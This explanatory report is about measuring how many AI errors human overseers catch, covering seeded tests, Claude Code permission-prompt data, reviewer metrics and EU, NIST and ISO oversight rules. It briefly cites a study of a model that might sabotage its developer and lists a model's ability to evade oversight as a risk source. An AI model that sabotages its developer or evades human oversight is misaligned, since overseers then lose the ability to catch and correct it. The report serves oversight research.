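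Harm at that level or above, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was also higher in the manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages cover only sessions the pipeline had already flagged as suspicious, so they aren't rates for all use. Across all sessions, the automated check could have the higher rate. For example, if the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, and missed no serious harm, the overall rates would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for the automated check. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind of session. Automated sessions can run for longer without interruption, which might give the pipeline more to flag.

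Users also chose their own mode, since the automated check wasn't yet the default, and they may have kept manual approval for more dangerous work. A model graded the sessions, so any tendency to misjudge what users had asked for would affect both percentages. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session used.

Despite those limits, the comparison is a useful check on Anthropic's seeded test, in which people missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check did. In the flagged sessions, serious harm was only 2.6 times as common under manual approval. Developers at work may catch more than the testers did, or the automated check may do worse on real commands than on clearly dangerous ones. The flagging may also have hidden part of the difference. A firm that took the eightfold ratio from the test should widen its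 range to include a ratio closer to 2.6.

To estimate a rate for all sessions, a company also has to examine a random sample of the unflagged ones, which takes a lot of work. If 1% of manual sessions are flagged and 6.3% of those contain serious harm, the harmful flagged sessions make up 0.063% of all manual sessions. Suppose reviewers then examine 3,000 unflagged sessions and find no serious harm. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of unflagged sessions could still contain serious harm, which would be more sessions than reviewers found among the flagged ones.

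### False threats in airport baggage

Airports can keep measuring the catch rate during normal work by using threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, and screeners don't know which bags will have one. If a screener reports the threat, they see a message that it was a test, and the picture disappears so that they can inspect the real bag. If they let it through, they see a message showing what they missed. The machine records every result, which makes this a continuous seeded test under the screeners' actual workload.

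Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used such records to study how workload affects screeners. When bags arrived quickly, detection got worse as a screening session went on. An airport could use that result to schedule shorter sessions at busy times.

The records are less reliable for judging individuals. Some threats are much harder to see than others, depending on the angle and what else is in the bag, so a screener who happens to get difficult images can score low. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling enough results for a proper statistical analysis and using a large, representative library of threats.

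The same arithmetic applies to people who check an AI system. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and 1% of them contain a planted error. After 20 working days, the reviewer has seen 40 planted errors. If they caught 80% of them, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%, which is too wide to detect a modest decline. Pooling the results of ten such reviewers would narrow it to about 76% to 84%.

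Screeners adapt to the projections, partly in useful ways. The feedback gives them practice, and projected threats are far more common than real ones, which should keep screeners expecting weapons and make them less likely to miss one. But if the library is small, they can memorise its images. A projected gun may also look slightly wrong, for example by overlapping the edge of the bag. Screeners who recognise projections can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Screeners can also raise their scores by reporting a threat whenever they are in doubt, so managers have to look at false alarms as well.

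Airports can guard against this by sending undercover testers through security with dummy weapons. An operator that continuously plants AI errors should likewise retire each error after a few uses, take new ones from recent failures, and occasionally have an outsider create errors by a different method. If the two sets are equally difficult, and reviewers catch 90% of the familiar errors and 60% of the outsider's, the estimate should use 60%.

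### When an estimate goes stale

An operator can't repeat every test each week, but it can watch for changes that make an old estimate unreliable. Signs of these changes become less informative once someone's pay or reputation depends on them.

| Warning sign | Why the estimate may no longer hold | How people can game the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs on a new model | The model may fail more or less often, and in ways that reviewers haven't learned to spot | A manager can call the change a minor update, so that nobody has to redo the estimate |
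| Each reviewer handles more cases | Reviewers have less time for each case or skip some | A manager can list people as reviewers who rarely review anything |
| Reviewers override the system less often | They may have stopped looking for errors | Reviewers can reject harmless outputs to meet a quota |
| Reviews get shorter | Reviewers may be skimming | Reviewers can keep a case open while they do something else |

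A fall in overrides is the hardest to interpret, because it is also what an operator would see if the model had improved. Measuring the new model's failure rate helps to settle the question. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the total number of outputs they override, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ failure rate

Suppose a model used to fail in 2% of cases, and reviewers caught 60% of the failures and never rejected a good output, so they overrode 1.2% of cases. A new model fails in 1% of cases, so the same catch rate would produce overrides in 0.6%. If reviewers override only 0.2%, they are catching at most 20% of failures. Uncaught failures then make up at least 0.8% of cases, which is no lower than with the old model, even though the new one fails half as often.

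Reviewers could hide this decline by rejecting another 0.4% of cases for trivial reasons. The override rate would return to the expected 0.6%, but they would still catch no more than 20% of failures. A second reviewer could detect the trivial rejections by checking a random sample of overrides to see how many would have prevented harm.

It helps to keep these indicators out of individual performance reviews and use them only to decide when to test again. An operator might commit to running a new seeded test after any change of model, or whenever cases per reviewer rise by a fifth. The manager whose budget pays for the test shouldn't be the one who decides whether it is due.

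## What laws, standards and company frameworks ask for

An operator can comply with a rule that "a person must review every output" whether its reviewers catch 90% of errors or 5%. An analyst can therefore check whether a law, standard or company policy requires human oversight, whether it requires evidence that the oversight works, and whether that evidence is used in a risk estimate.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to meet their separate duties under the Act. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international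 standard for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it.

| Document | Human oversight | Evidence that it works | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Required only indirectly, through general testing | Required from the developer, with no catch rate |
| EU Code of Practice | Listed as a possible source of risk | Covered only by a general aim to assess safeguards | Required, but can be in words |
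| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended, by any method | Recommended, by any method |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One control among many | Left to general monitoring and internal audits | Required, with no catch rate |

None of the four sets a minimum catch rate or tells anyone to measure one.

### The EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between the developer (the "provider") and the operator (the "deployer"). Their oversight duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them, and National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

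Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These abilities resemble the conditions for effective oversight in the section on mapping, but the article doesn't address what an overseer might lose by using them.

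The article also requires developers to supply a system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice still swayed the physicians who had trained to spot language models' errors. A developer can display a warning but doesn't control how many cases each reviewer handles, which is up to the operator.

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 adds a two-person rule. The operator can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Suppose each person would confirm 10% of false matches. Both would then confirm 1% of false matches if they judge independently, and 5.5% at THERP's "high" level of dependence. A careful operator could read "separately" as a reason to hide the first person's verdict from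 the second, but the article doesn't say so explicitly. The article also doesn't prevent the software's proposed match from influencing both people, as the flag may have influenced the ETS reviewers.

The two-person rule may not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match there can lead to arrest or deportation, so an analyst should check whether the rule applies before counting a second reviewer in the risk estimate.

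Article 26, also on the European Commission's website, requires the operator to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it, and operators remain free to organise their own resources. A bank that gives a well-trained reviewer 400 cases a day could therefore argue that it complies.

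The Act's strongest basis for a seeded test is its risk management article, Article 9, on the same European Commission site. Developers must test high-risk systems for compliance with a set of requirements that includes Article 14, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A regulator could read this as a duty to measure how many errors overseers catch. But a developer could argue that it only has to show that the stop button works and the display is readable. The documentation rules don't settle which reading is right, because they require an assessment of the oversight measures a system needs, and a developer can describe what overseers should do without reporting how well they do it.

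Under the Act's internal procedure, the developer checks its own documents. Under the external procedure, an independent body can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the developer's. It could ask for a seeded test, although the Act doesn't mention one.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider how much training and experience to expect from the operator, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. But the article covers only risks that the developer could reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A developer can't hire more radiologists for a hospital that buys its software, so it may leave the effect of overwork out of its estimate. The hospital could measure that effect, but Article 26 doesn't require it to estimate the risk. Article 27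 requires some operators, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and describe their oversight, but they needn't report what share of the system's errors that oversight catches.

The developer and its customers could close this gap together. Operators must monitor high-risk systems and pass relevant information to the developer, which must use monitoring data when evaluating further risks. If 50 hospitals each planted 20 errors, the developer would have 1,000 results. With an overall catch rate of 90%, the 95% interval would be about 88% to 92%, or wider if catch rates varied a lot between hospitals. The results would also show whether some hospitals caught far fewer errors than others.

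Many operators may not even be ready to describe their oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists human oversight documentation among the gaps regulators are likely to find. That is a practitioner's impression and doesn't show how common the gap is. Article 26 also requires operators to keep a system's logs for at least six months. An operator that wants to know whether reviews have become shorter over a year will have to keep the logs longer.

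The Act may do more to limit how long a failure lasts. An operator with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend it and alert the developer and the regulator. If a regulator finds that a system breaks the rules, the regulator must set a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting the problem. A fault that causes 100 wrong decisions a day would cause another 2,100 in those three weeks. But this period begins only after the regulator makes its finding, so an analyst still has to estimate how long discovery and investigation will take.

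### The EU Code of Practice

The Code covers far fewer companies than the high-risk rules. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, the Code's lead drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would come under these duties. The legal duties behind the Code have applied since August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

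The Code concerns "systemic risks", which come from the most capable models and could affect the EU market or society as a whole. It doesn't require a person to oversee what a model does, but its appendices list "level of human oversight" as a possible source of such risks, with the model's degree of autonomy as an example. This covers whether a person can check the model's actions, but not how well they check. A coding agent that asks permission for every command would have a high level of oversight by this measure, even if its user approved 86% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. The appendices also list the number of users and a model's ability to evade oversight, so a developer has grounds to include exposure and errors made deliberately hard to find in its risk estimates.

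Human behaviour fits more clearly under the Code's requirement for risk modelling. The Code defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk could lead to harm. If a person could stop the harm along one of these pathways, the model should include the chance that they fail to, as the event tree for the coding agent did. Hoffmann suggests starting the modelling with the six mechanisms of harm, which include failures of human oversight.

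Developers then have to estimate the probability and severity of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major improvement on current practice, and says the estimate "quantifies" both probability and severity. But the Code also accepts a label such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Such labels can hide the effect of oversight, as the broad likelihood levels did in the coding example.

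A developer's decision to release a model may depend little on this estimate. The Code requires most risk tiers to be based on the model's capabilities, and adding risk estimates is optional. This makes sense when a model can't cause the harm. When it can, the developer has to rely on safeguards and allow a safety margin for their limitations. The margin must account for safeguards that people might get around or turn off, such as the permission prompts that a quarter of Claude Code sessions began without. It must also account for uncertainty in the assessment, and one of the Code's examples is how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose earlier estimates were typically half the harm that occurred has good reason to raise its next one.

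Developers must explain in their reports to the EU's AI Office how they assume people will use the model, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case for release. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A hospital could ask for the full assumptions before it signs a contract.

### NIST, ISO/IEC and Illinois

NIST's framework recommends that "processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". It doesn't specify how to assess them, so an organisation could plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch, or ask a manager whether the process seems adequate. The framework also recommends documenting risks that an organisation can't or won't measure. An operator that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers catch should therefore write "not measured", which is more useful to an analyst than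 writing that oversight is "in place".

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess their AI risks and audit their own management systems. Its guidance on responsible use includes human reviewers who can override a system. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk. Certification shows that an auditor found a suitable management process, but two hospitals could both be certified when staff at one catch 90% of errors and staff at the other catch 40%, so a certificate is not a reason to raise an estimated catch rate.

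Illinois has an audit law for large AI developers. How much such an audit helps a risk estimate depends on what the auditor tests. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its written policy can confirm that reviews took place, but won't learn what share of errors the reviewers catch if the company has never measured it. To support a figure for that catch rate, the auditor would have to plant errors or examine the raw results of the company's own test with planted errors.

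### What AI companies publish

Developers can test their own staff and products, so their documents could contain the missing numbers, but the main frameworks rely more on judgement. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" and relies on internal review of a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies revise these documents often, so an analyst should check the current version.

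In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic considered whether one of its models might act against the company's interests in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", partly because of its internal monitoring and security. An analyst can't use a phrase like this in a calculation. It would be more useful to know how much higher the company would put the risk if staff missed half the warnings they received.

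Anthropic has published a measurement of user behaviour, the testers' 13.6% catch rate in Claude Code. This shows that a developer can measure such an input to a risk estimate, at least for a common task.

A company that promises to act on incidents should also measure how long its response takes. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks don't always name who would act. A company can check its own arrangements with unannounced drills, in which staff receive a realistic warning and the company records how long they take to restrict a test copy of the model. Suppose they take 30 minutes in eight drills and ten hours in the other two, because the person with authority was asleep. The average is 2.4 hours, but a risk estimate should also include the one-in-five chance of a ten-hour delay.

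Company frameworks can also leave out a whole type of harm, and good oversight of the risks they list is little evidence of how well a company handles the others. An AI Frontiers article criticises Anthropic's then-current framework for not addressing manipulation, and Meta's for omitting loss of control.

If a document mentions staff review but gives no catch rate, the analyst can calculate the harm twice, once with a catch rate of zero and once with the best rate measured on a similar task. If the decision is the same in both cases, the missing number doesn't matter. If it changes, the analyst should ask the company for a test.

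### Whether oversight rules do harm

Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He says the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use.

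Suppose an agency is considering software that, without human review, would wrongly cut the benefits of 5,000 people a year. If the agency assumes that caseworkers will catch 90% of these errors, it expects to harm 500 people a year and may go ahead. If caseworkers actually catch 20%, 4,000 people are harmed. Without the promise of human review, the agency might have rejected the software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In the Uber case, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was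 partly to blame, but the NTSB had also faulted Uber's supervision.

Legal duties could strengthen this tendency. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if a system causes harm. An operator could write instructions that nobody has time to follow, then blame the overseer for not following them. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Article 26 offers some protection because it requires the operator to give overseers authority and support. How much it protects them depends on whether regulators treat an impossible workload as a breach.

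A duty to test oversight would partly answer both criticisms. If the agency in the example had to measure its catch rate before launch, it would learn that review stops only 20% of errors, and it could no longer use the caseworkers to justify the software. A test under normal working conditions would also help a blamed reviewer, who could show that colleagues with the same workload missed just as many errors. Green similarly proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their planned oversight works, and justify using an algorithm at all, before the public reviews and approves their plans.

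Testing would answer only part of the objection. Even if reviewers caught 95% of a system's errors, a government might have no good reason to use it. A company could also run a test with easy errors and advertise the result, or use individual reviewers' scores to find someone to blame. A useful testing duty would therefore require realistic errors, an independent tester, published results for the operation as a whole and a set response to poor results. The simplest rule would bar an operator from claiming a higher catch rate in its risk estimate than its test supports.

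### Questions to ask about someone else's estimate

Someone who has to judge a finished estimate can start with these questions:

1. What harm does the estimate cover, who suffers it, and over how many uses?
2. Did the catch rate come from a test of these overseers, a test of other people, or a judgement?
3. If there was a test, who chose the errors, how many were there, and how often did overseers object to good outputs?
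4. What share of outputs does nobody check?
5. What happens to an overseer who objects and turns out to be wrong?
6. If there is a second check, how many of the first check's misses does it catch?
7. Who can stop the system, and how long did they take the last time they tried?
8. Which uncertain input could change the decision?
9. How many incidents in the first few months would show that the estimate was too low, and who would count them?
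10. Does the person who made the estimate gain from a low number?
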